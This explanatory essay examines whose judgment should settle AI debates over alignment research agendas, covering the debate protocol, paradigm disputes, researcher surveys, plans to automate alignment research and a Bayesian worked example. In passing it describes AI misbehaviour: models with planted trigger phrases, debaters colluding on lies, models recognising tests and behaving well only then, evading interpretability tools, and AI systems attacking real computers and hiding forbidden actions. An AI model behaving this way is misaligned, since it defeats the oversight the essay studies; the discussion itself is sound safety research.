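# Whose judgment should settle AI debates over alignment research agendas?

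## What alignment researchers disagree about, and how AI debate works

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment researchers share that aim but agree much less about how to reach it. For example, if a funder could pay for one more year of research, some competent researchers would spend it on a mathematical theory of what agents are, while others would spend it on experiments on the AI models that companies run today. More data might not resolve this disagreement, because the researchers also disagree about which data matter.

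AI debate is one proposal for getting reliable answers to questions that are too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward that trains them. A developer could put the funder's question to such a debate. It would then be an agenda debate, meaning a debate about which line of research deserves effort or whether a given line is sound. An impartial judge would be hard to find, because anyone expert enough to follow the arguments has probably spent years working in one of the research traditions being judged.

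### Two camps

A research agenda is a programme of work with its own problem statement, methods and standard of success. Alignment researchers pursue dozens of agendas and fall into camps based on shared assumptions about what the problem is and what would solve it. The funder's question concerns a dispute between two of these camps.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed agents are. Its researchers want results that hold for systems of any ability, including systems far more capable than their overseers and built in ways nobody has thought of yet. One topic is embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they act on. A real AI system runs on hardware that it might alter, and it is too small to hold a complete model of surroundings that include itself. Textbook decision theory instead places the agent outside its world, so researchers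 are looking for an account of good reasoning that applies to embedded agents. One result, logical induction, concerns reasoners that cannot work out every consequence of their beliefs. It provides a criterion for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and an algorithm that provably meets that criterion.

For this camp, progress towards a solution means defining something people had only described vaguely, and proving theorems about it. Its evidence is proofs and counterexamples. An experiment on a current chatbot would do little to show whether the definition was the right one.

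Researchers in prosaic alignment assume that advanced AI will come from methods like today's machine learning, and they try to align systems built that way. For example, some study "model organisms", a term borrowed from biologists' mice and fruit flies. They deliberately train a language model to have a fault, such as good behaviour that stops whenever a certain phrase appears, then test how often a safety technique or detection tool works on it. Prosaic researchers regard a solution as a method of training or oversight that developers can use and that keeps working on the next, stronger model. They count measurements on real systems as evidence, and give little weight to a theorem about an idealised agent until someone shows that trained networks resemble that agent.

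Alignment researchers disagree largely about how much evidence from today's systems shows about more capable ones. At one extreme is the view that a method that aligns present models will also align much more capable ones, so alignment is an ordinary experimental science. At the other is the view that success on present models is no evidence about a system that can recognise the test and outwit it, and that there may be no second attempt. Most researchers hold a position somewhere between these. Depending on their own position, judges who accept the same experimental data may consider it strong or weak evidence. Theoretical work has a similar problem, since its idealisations may not fit the networks that companies build, and its results may come after the systems that needed them.

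### Paradigms, and a field without one

The usual vocabulary for this sort of disagreement comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalled spending a year mostly among social scientists and being struck by their open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists rarely had such arguments, though he doubted that their answers were firmer. He attributed the difference to paradigms, which are recognised achievements that for a time supply a community with "model problems and solutions". Newton's *Opticks* did this for eighteenth-century students of light. Kuhn called research that builds on such an achievement normal science. People who learned from the same models seldom disagree about fundamentals, so they can do precise, specialised work without arguing from first principles.

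Before a field has its first paradigm, its researchers work in rival schools. Until the end of the seventeenth century, some thought light was particles coming off objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and others thought it involved an emanation from the eye. Each school concentrated on the phenomena its own theory explained best and left the rest for later. Every writer had to rebuild the subject from the ground up, and often wrote as much to address rival schools as to describe nature.

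Early research on electricity shows why this matters for anyone judging an agenda. One group treated attraction as fundamental and repulsion as a side effect, while another thought of electricity as a fluid. According to Kuhn, the fluid theory could barely explain the known attractions and repulsions, but it gave several of its followers the idea of bottling the fluid. This led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, and Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to make his theory the field's paradigm. If a jury from the attraction school had rated the fluid programme around 1740, it would have had good reasons to mark it down.

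Kuhn conceded in his preface that his distinction between the two periods was too schematic, since each competing school already follows "something much like a paradigm". Alignment camps fit that description well. Each has its own exemplary results, trusted methods and sense of what a good problem looks like.

This is a problem for debate because, as Kuhn argued, each side in a dispute over paradigms uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm. Such a circular argument can be correct and very persuasive, but it cannot compel someone who refuses to reason from within the paradigm. Kuhn was writing about scientific revolutions, where he saw "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". He later stressed that scientists share some broad criteria for choosing between theories, but he did not think these criteria forced a single choice. In a debate over alignment agendas, nobody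 has even settled which community is the relevant one.

Alignment researchers call their own field "pre-paradigmatic". *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the agent foundations group Dovetail, applies the word to both that specialty and alignment in general, meaning that researchers have no agreed concepts, theories and methods for making progress. The group does think that people agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm, so it describes many of its own projects as "deconfusion" or as the search for definitions. A prosaic researcher might not count a better definition as a result, even after a year of work.

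Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objects to forcing a single paradigm on the field. He describes alignment as the search for a solution to the problem "make AIs well-behaved", and says that both "AIs" and "well-behaved" are still vague. One way to unify the field would be to organise it around a fundamental abstraction such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But a science's first paradigm often turns out to be badly suited to the questions that later generations find fundamental, and replacing it takes decades at best. That is too slow to rely on alone if powerful AI may come soon. The alternative would be to settle the meaning of both terms now and make everyone work within those definitions. This would rule out further research on the terms, which Shimi thinks the field still needs.

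Shimi would rather let several paradigms coexist and have researchers state their working assumptions. Readers replied that they knew of nobody who wanted to rush the field into one paradigm, and Shimi admitted having heard that view only in private conversation. Shimi's objection still applies to a debate over agendas, though, because a single judge could impose a paradigm even if nobody had proposed one. The judge's existing assumptions about what "AIs" will be like would settle much of the case.

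### What surveys of researchers show

Surveys give some idea of how divided the field is in practice, though they are small and none included quite the funder's question.

In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of them recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents were most excited about evaluations, which test what models can do or tend to do, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Prosaic approaches, such as eliminating deception and making goals robust, came next, and theoretical approaches came last. Yet the same respondents generally thought that existing research was not on track to solve alignment and that existing agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues warned against treating the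 ranking as a reason to stop theoretical work, which fits the company's interest in neglected approaches, most of which are theoretical. The data are now more than two years old.

Respondents predicted the community's ranking of research directions with impressive accuracy. If people know which directions their colleagues favour, an AI debater can presumably learn this too and tailor its arguments to those preferences.

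The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced a more detailed ranking. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research, and 53 took part. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the areas with too few ratings and ranked the remaining 76 by the product of their two average scores. Four of those areas are relevant here.

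| Research area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |

These ratings favour experiments, but they are weaker evidence for a funder than they first appear. "Tractable" meant that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. That is a reasonable thing for a funder to ask, but it is also close to a prosaic researcher's idea of good work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term approaches. They also encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew, so different experts scored different areas. Nine people rated the area in 4th place and eleven rated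 the one in 59th, and it is not known how many rated both.

The averages also don't show how much raters disagreed about a single area. The variance of the scores was about 0.5 for monitoring but 2.8 for building verifiable and robust AI architectures, where scores typically fell about 1.7 points from the average on a scale spanning only four points. Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability, had the next-highest variance, at about 2.6, but only six or seven raters scored it. Neither decision theory nor embedded agency is among the ten most disputed areas. The split between the two camps is evidently not the only one, and a judge from the prosaic side could still be partisan about interpretability.

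A 2026 survey by the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) bears on that last dispute. A panel of 14 researchers rated the statement that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The average was +0.4, close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Answers spread evenly over all eleven points would have given about 3.2, so the panel was fairly close to having no common view. One member thought the tools would still work given reasonable precautions, while another expected an evolutionary arms race. In the wider community poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 84% agreed with the statement.

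The survey cannot represent the field. It had only fourteen respondents, and CaML notes that they probably care more than most alignment researchers about non-human welfare and s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale. The survey also did not separate neutral respondents from unsure ones. Still, it shows that experts can differ widely over a premise that much prosaic alignment work depends on, since a safety test that a deceptive model can pass is weak evidence of safety.

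### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems on questions whose answers people cannot check without help.

1. Two AI agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same, though an agenda debate would normally begin from opposing ones.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
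4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge needs instructions, and the paper's example is to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The agents can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself. After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and take the model's answer.

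Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The agents have followed only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but if both are strong players, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can still learn something about which is the better player by seeing who wins.

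The case for debate depends on the central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, lying is a losing strategy, and Irving and colleagues hope that training settles into an equilibrium where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They call this an empirical claim that has to be established for each setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda published later the same year, lists as an open question whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

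There is also a mathematical argument for optimism. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a debate and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Alice argues for yes and makes a statement x, and Bob argues for no and replies with y. If both play perfectly, the debate about a question q ends in "yes" exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when Alice has some statement to which Bob has no winning reply. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of rounds may grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, debate can decide every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge working alone could handle only problems with a quick solution. With two strong debaters, a weak judge goes a very long way.

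According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, we can *choose* a judge such that perfect play solves the problem. The proof uses a judge, H, chosen to fit the question, so it gives no assurance about a judge chosen for some other reason. Because H is part of the formula, changing H can turn a "yes" into a "no" even when the question stays the same and both debaters play perfectly.

### What "correct" means when only the judge can say

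Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, each committing to its claim in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

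Those percentages could be calculated because every image had a label that defined success. The judge had also been trained on labelled images before the game began. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which is sensible wherever accuracy can be looked up.

The holiday example requires a judge who can rank pairs of destinations, and the judge's own taste is the right standard because the judge is the one going. The funder's question has no label to check an answer against, and no one person's taste settles it. It is a conceptual question, meaning that no ground truth is accessible and no agreed method would resolve it, though arguments can still make progress. "Agent foundations is the better use of the year" could be correct in two senses. The first is that funding it would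 in fact lead to safer AI, but checking this would require comparing two futures, at most one of which will happen. The second is that the claim survives every objection the other side can raise before this judge. Training rewards only the second kind of correctness. Supporters of debate hope the two coincide, but that depends on whether the judge's standards are good, which the camps dispute.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea because there is no prior definition of honesty to apply. The agents could collude on a consistent pair of lies. The design therefore needs an opponent who gains by exposing a falsehood, and hence a judge who can recognise when one has been exposed.

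They also saw that belief bias could mislead a judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both agents accept but the judge does not. Their suggested remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges and knowing which questions people cannot judge with confidence.

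Debates over research agendas raise two more of the paper's worries. The first is that a debate follows a single line of argument, whereas a choice between agendas rests on many weak considerations, such as track records, guesses about how AI will develop and the supply of people able to do the work. The debaters can summarise the evidence and attack each other's summaries, but Irving and colleagues are unsure that this gives the right result when the considerations can't simply be added together. The second worry is how to handle questions nobody can answer, which may well include the funder's. The judge is supposed to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. This will be hard to argue to a judge who finds one camp's case obvious, but the debate becomes useless if the judge accepts it too readily.

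The judge's standards will affect many debates. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect developers to train a second model to predict the judge's decisions and let it settle most debates. A preference for measurable results, or for theorems, would then shape thousands of verdicts that no person reads, and through them the answers the finished system gives without debate. This matters most if AI systems do alignment research themselves, as some developers plan.

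## Who judges research directions in plans to automate alignment research

A leading plan for aligning very capable AI is to have AI systems do a growing share of the alignment research. Somebody would still have to decide which directions these systems pursue. For now, people do, even at companies where AI agents do much of the day-to-day work.

Working without human intervention, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Task lengths are the time a person would need. Staff also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding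 at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex inference coding (writing the code that runs a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

A researcher had already chosen each of these tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still decide what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to expand, halt or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a classification by the research group Epoch AI, whose first category, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, but volume is a poor measure of influence because a one-paragraph plan can direct a month of coding. The September success rates also covered only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome,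 so they leave out the choice of an agenda, which has no such outcome.

Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November figures criticised the agents' research judgment. According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last.

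Political science offers similar evidence. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also mention broader analyses that put AI's "experimental research taste" above an expert baseline, so the gap in choosing questions may be closing or may depend on the field. Any such test needs a standard for judging which questions are better, and alignment researchers don't share one.

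### An agenda choice made by people

Anthropic's interpretability team recently made this kind of choice. Its main project had been to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

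One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so people who read only a model's text may catch fewer problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

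These are good reasons, and measurements support some of them, but no measurement could settle whether 18 months is the right horizon. Someone who expects a sudden jump to far more capable systems could accept every fact Lindsey gives and still want the team to pursue full understanding, because they think a partial tool will fail when it matters most.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that it considers critical to advanced AI going well and that suit its strengths. Both teams used their own judgment about what would matter, which is the part of research that is hardest to hand over to AI.

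### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a precise measurement improved | Much of the work of making AI more capable |
| "Normal science" | They ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct | Biology, physics, mathematics |
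| "Conceptual research" | Experiments and formal methods give little help, so they rely on "just thinking about it" | Philosophy, futurism, some political debate |

"Normal science" here means a way of checking work, whereas Kuhn used the term for research that builds on a shared achievement. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, but a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress on conceptual research.

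Prosaic alignment and agent foundations both involve normal science and conceptual work. An experiment on a model organism is normal science, and so is a proof about logical induction, because mathematicians can check it. Deciding what either result means for a future AI system is conceptual. A prosaic researcher has to argue that a fault planted in a current model resembles one that might arise by itself in a stronger model, while an agent foundations researcher has to argue that an idealised reasoner has something in common with a trained network. The funder's question depends on both arguments, so it is conceptual even if every result the debaters cite is sound.

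Carlsmith would automate the checkable work first. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical work on the evaluation problem, such as testing ways for AI to help people supervise AI, studying how a model's behaviour on easy-to-check tasks carries over to harder ones, and looking for ways to detect scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). People could then use the improved methods to automate conceptual research. The goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term Carlsmith takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike for AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People might still supervise such a system, for example by reviewing its work as it appears and intervening only when they find a problem.

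This order has a practical advantage, because work can start before the camps resolve their dispute. But it is also a choice of agenda, because it assigns most of the early AI labour to experiments. A researcher who thinks experiments on present systems reveal little about much stronger ones would expect the results to be a poor guide to the conceptual work. Carlsmith considers the common arguments that empirical methods are inadequate for alignment and does not find them decisive, but a judge from agent foundations might.

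Better evaluation methods may not remove the need for expert judges either. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how AI assistance could let average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback, so a developer might easily collect most of its feedback from one camp.

### Does ordinary science need conceptual progress too?

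In the essay's comments on LessWrong, one reader objected that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter had been looking up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10, and repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter explained that researchers had got the shorter figure by measuring how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between cells and wrongly assuming that reabsorption cleared it, when it was probably diffusing away. It takes conceptual thought to notice that an experiment doesn't measure what the researchers think it measures, and the commenter expected some empirical alignment research to have the same flaw.

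Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that the division concerns the tools available for evaluating research, not the skills needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could evaluate it with predictions and mathematics. Similarly, once someone suggests that a neurotransmitter diffuses away before cells reabsorb it, an experiment could plausibly test the idea.

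The commenter still objected that a person can usually check an AI system's report that a paper lacks a key idea if the system supplies the idea, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, provided the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas, developers face much the same problem elsewhere, for example when they ask AI to suggest a better network architecture, so they have commercial reasons to solve it.

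That answer works best where missing an idea eventually leads to a disappointing number, but a debate over agendas produces no such number. The judge can assess the directions that the debaters mention but can't confirm that they have mentioned every important one, and the judge's camp affects which omissions they notice. A prosaic judge might approve a plan without noticing that it leaves out embedded agency, and an agent foundations judge might not notice that a plan lacks tests of monitoring tools.

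Another commenter said that in biology, some people work out the right answer early from indirect hints, then collect more and more direct evidence until the doubters have to accept it. The commenter said philosophers can rarely settle arguments this way, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them can rise to senior posts and hire others who agree. If the conceptual side of alignment is like philosophy in this respect, a judge's seniority is weak evidence of good judgment about agendas.

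### Steering research as a fuzzy task

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine what people would have to judge under such a plan. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original debate proposal. They assume the AI agents are not scheming and ask how the research could still mislead everyone.

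In the plan they describe, each generation of agents helps people align the next. The result is an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Work on crisp tasks can still contain mistakes. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mathematicians can recognise such an error whatever school they belong to.

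Fuzzy tasks lack clear success criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't specify exactly how. Human judgment is systematically flawed on "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among these, which is close to the funder's question. Steering involves allocating resources between directions, assessing whether each one is worth pursuing, and checking that the research as a whole is broad enough.

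Bowkis and colleagues use the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing and revising their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely rely on the same process, because a developer that trusts an overoptimistic assessment might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Choosing a bad research agenda is less immediately dangerous, but the choice determines what evidence will exist when someone writes the assessment.

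The role of human judgment would change as automation advances. Early on, people would set the targets and high-level directions and decide how far the results apply outside the experiments, while agents would optimise measurements, build tests and monitor other models. Later, agents would invent new research paradigms and metrics, propose directions within them and increasingly write the safety assessments. People would still steer the research at a high level and allocate resources, a role that Bowkis and colleagues compare to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

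By that stage, the human funders would be choosing among options prepared by agents trained on human approval. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such training makes research look correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch. If the reviewers all came from one camp, many of those errors would probably lie in assumptions that camp takes for granted.

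### Where one judge is not enough

Debate is a scalable oversight method, one of a family that aims to let people supervise work they couldn't evaluate unaided. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier subtasks, have a person judge each one, and combine the answers into a verdict on the original question. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They expect some subtasks of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks to remain difficult, and experts to disagree about them.

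Their example is how relevant an experiment on a particular model organism is to whether the next agent is scheming. This is a small part of a safety assessment, but prosaic and agent foundations judges would probably answer it differently, for the same reasons they disagree about whole agendas. Misjudging the experiment's relevance could invalidate any assessment that cites it, and the protocol has no step for discovering that another expert would have answered differently.

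### Ten papers and one assumption

Combining the answers causes further problems, even when each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by agents, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, such as the persona selection model, which explains an AI assistant's behaviour as that of a character the underlying model has learned to play. Anyone who then treated the papers as independent evidence would be too confident that the next agent is not scheming.

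Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the next agent is scheming. If the shared assumption is right, each paper's result is twice as likely to come from an agent that is not scheming as from one that is. Ten such results, otherwise independent, multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that after reading the papers the reviewer still gives a probability *d* that the assumption is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability stays at 50%. Overall,

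P(scheming) = 0.5*d* + (1 − *d*)/1,025.

If *d* is 20%, the probability of scheming is about 10%, a hundred times the first figure. Ten more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it, because they shrink only the second term. With the original ten papers, a reviewer whose *d* is 1% gets about 0.6%, and one whose *d* is 60% gets about 30%. The reviewers' opinion of the assumption therefore affects the result far more than the number of papers they read.

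Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated uncertainty. Agents share training data and may share a reward model, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and concepts. The judges' camp could contribute to all three. Suppose a developer asks only prosaic alignment researchers to rate research proposals. They rate experiments highly when those experiments assume future systems will resemble today's, and a reward model trained on their ratings instils the same preference in every agent. The agents then propose more such experiments, and the reviewers don't question the assumption because they share it. Eventually ten papers depend on it, though nobody decided to take that risk. Using only judges from agent foundations could create a similar problem, with agents producing ten valid theorems about an idealised agent that no trained network resembles.

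The same caution applies to the two interpretability teams. Their similar decisions, announced a year apart at competing companies, may reflect a shared mistake, because both teams study large language models with similar methods. A funder who treats the decisions as expert evidence against trying to understand networks completely should therefore give the second less weight than the first.

### What breaking up the question can still achieve

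Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition still helps as long as people can judge each subtask correctly more easily than the main task, even if some subtasks remain fuzzy. How often this holds in alignment research is an open question.

Decomposing the funder's question seems to offer some gains of this kind. A judge could ask whether a theorem's proof is valid, or whether a detection tool found the planted fault more often than a simpler tool did. Both camps should be able to agree on the answers, but they would still disagree about whether the theorem applies to trained networks and whether the tool would work on a model that is trying to evade it. Decomposition would at least show a funder where the judge's camp affects the verdict, which a single vote for one agenda would hide. Rating individual arguments, which a later section examines, relies on a similar hope.

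The funder would then have to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues note that this is straightforward in debate, which breaks a claim into a deductive argument. In a safety assessment, each subtask produces a probability, and the probabilities are correlated in complicated ways. One technique they mention, from research on safety cases, is to map the dependencies between pieces of evidence in a Bayesian network. This works for dependencies that somebody has noticed, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but an assumption that every reviewer shares is much less likely to be included.

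Bowkis and colleagues also suggest improving the judges through careful selection and training, clearer interfaces and structured deliberation, but expect this to be insufficient because human judgment has fundamental limits. To find out what helps, they propose experiments on tasks that are hard for non-experts to supervise but easy for experts. Researchers could treat the experts' answers as ground truth and measure how much a protocol improves the non-experts' judgments. To test a choice between agendas this way, however, they would first have to decide which camp's experts to use.

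Their other suggestion is to use finished research projects that are too recent for the AI agents to have seen in training. A protocol's designers could then use the known results to test whether the protocol leads judges to the right conclusion. When the outcome is clear, such as whether a technique worked, the designers would not have to choose a camp. The test would help less with deciding whether a year of theory had been worth funding, since the camps could disagree about that even after reading the finished work.

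## A worked example: one debate, two judges, two verdicts

The debate in this example and its numbers are invented. Two AIs debate the claim that methods which make current AI models behave well will carry over to much stronger ones. Much prosaic alignment work depends on something like this claim. The defender argues that it is true, and the critic argues that it is false. Two judges read the same transcript, and each decides for the side they think is more likely to be right.

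Judge A works in prosaic alignment and starts with an 80% probability that the claim is true. Judge B works in agent foundations and starts at 20%. The defender's evidence is two experiments. In each, researchers developed a safety method on one model and found that it still worked on a model ten times larger. The critic accepts both results, so the debate is only about what they mean.

### How each judge reads the experiments

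Bayes' rule gives the standard way to revise a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, where 80% becomes 4 to 1 and 20% becomes 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose both judges think that an experiment like this would succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The ratio is then 3, and two independent successes multiply the odds by 9. Judge A's odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, or about 97%, and Judge B's rise from 1:4 to 9:4, or about 69%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 28, and both decide for the defender. Two more successes would take Judge B to 95%.

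But B may not accept that ratio. The larger model was still far weaker than the systems the claim is about, so B may think the method had a 90% chance of working on that model whether or not the claim is true. The ratio is then 1, so B stays at 20%.

B could also have a reason to count success slightly against the claim. Perhaps the most likely way for the methods to fail is that models learn to recognise tests and behave well during them. A model that had started to do this would pass more reliably than one that hadn't. If B expects success 72% of the time when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, and two successes lower B's probability to 14%.

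| How B reads a success | Likelihood ratio | B after two successes | B after ten | B decides for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier if the claim is true, as A thinks | 3 | 69% | Over 99.9% | Defender |
| Equally likely either way | 1 | 20% | 20% | Critic |
| Slightly likelier if the claim is false | 0.8 | 14% | 3% | Critic |

All three versions of B follow Bayes' rule correctly. More successful experiments bring B closer to A only if B shares A's view of what a success means. If B thinks success is equally likely either way, even a hundred successes from the defender would give B no reason to change position. If B's ratio is 0.8, each new success widens the disagreement.

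The debaters can still argue about the ratio. For example, the defender could describe an experiment in which the model could not tell it was being tested. The defender could also check B's consistency, because anyone who counts success against a claim has to count failure in its favour. On B's figures, a failure has a 28% chance if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so a single failed experiment should raise B's probability for the claim from 20% to 41%. (The same failure would lower A's from 80% to 36%.) If B finds that absurd, B's ratio of 0.8 is wrong.

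Suppose the defender persuades B only partly, so that B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's reading of the experiments is right and a 50% chance that success is 90% likely either way. Further successes then soon stop helping, as with the ten papers in the previous section that shared one assumption. B is at 31% after two successes and can never pass 33%, however many more follow. To get B above 50%, the defender has to bring B's doubt about the experiments below 25%.

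### When people with different evidence must agree

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to rule out lasting disagreement of this sort. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that both know the figures, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

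Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin. Two people start out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, each can infer less from the other's figure, and one exchange may not bring them to agreement. But if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will end up with the same one.

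The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's probability for the event is *q*₁ in each of those situations, so its average across them is also *q*₁. That average is the prior probability of the event, given that one of those situations holds. By the same reasoning, it is *q*₂ for the second person. Since they share a prior, the two averages are the same, so *q*₁ equals *q*₂.

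Judges in an agenda debate are unlikely to meet these conditions. Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough. Aumann gives an example with four possible states in which one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They still differ because one of them is unsure what the other knows. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. These include common knowledge of which prior the two people share and common knowledge that both update on it in the standard way. Judge A might well suspect that B is too attached to theory to update properly, and B might suspect something similar of A.

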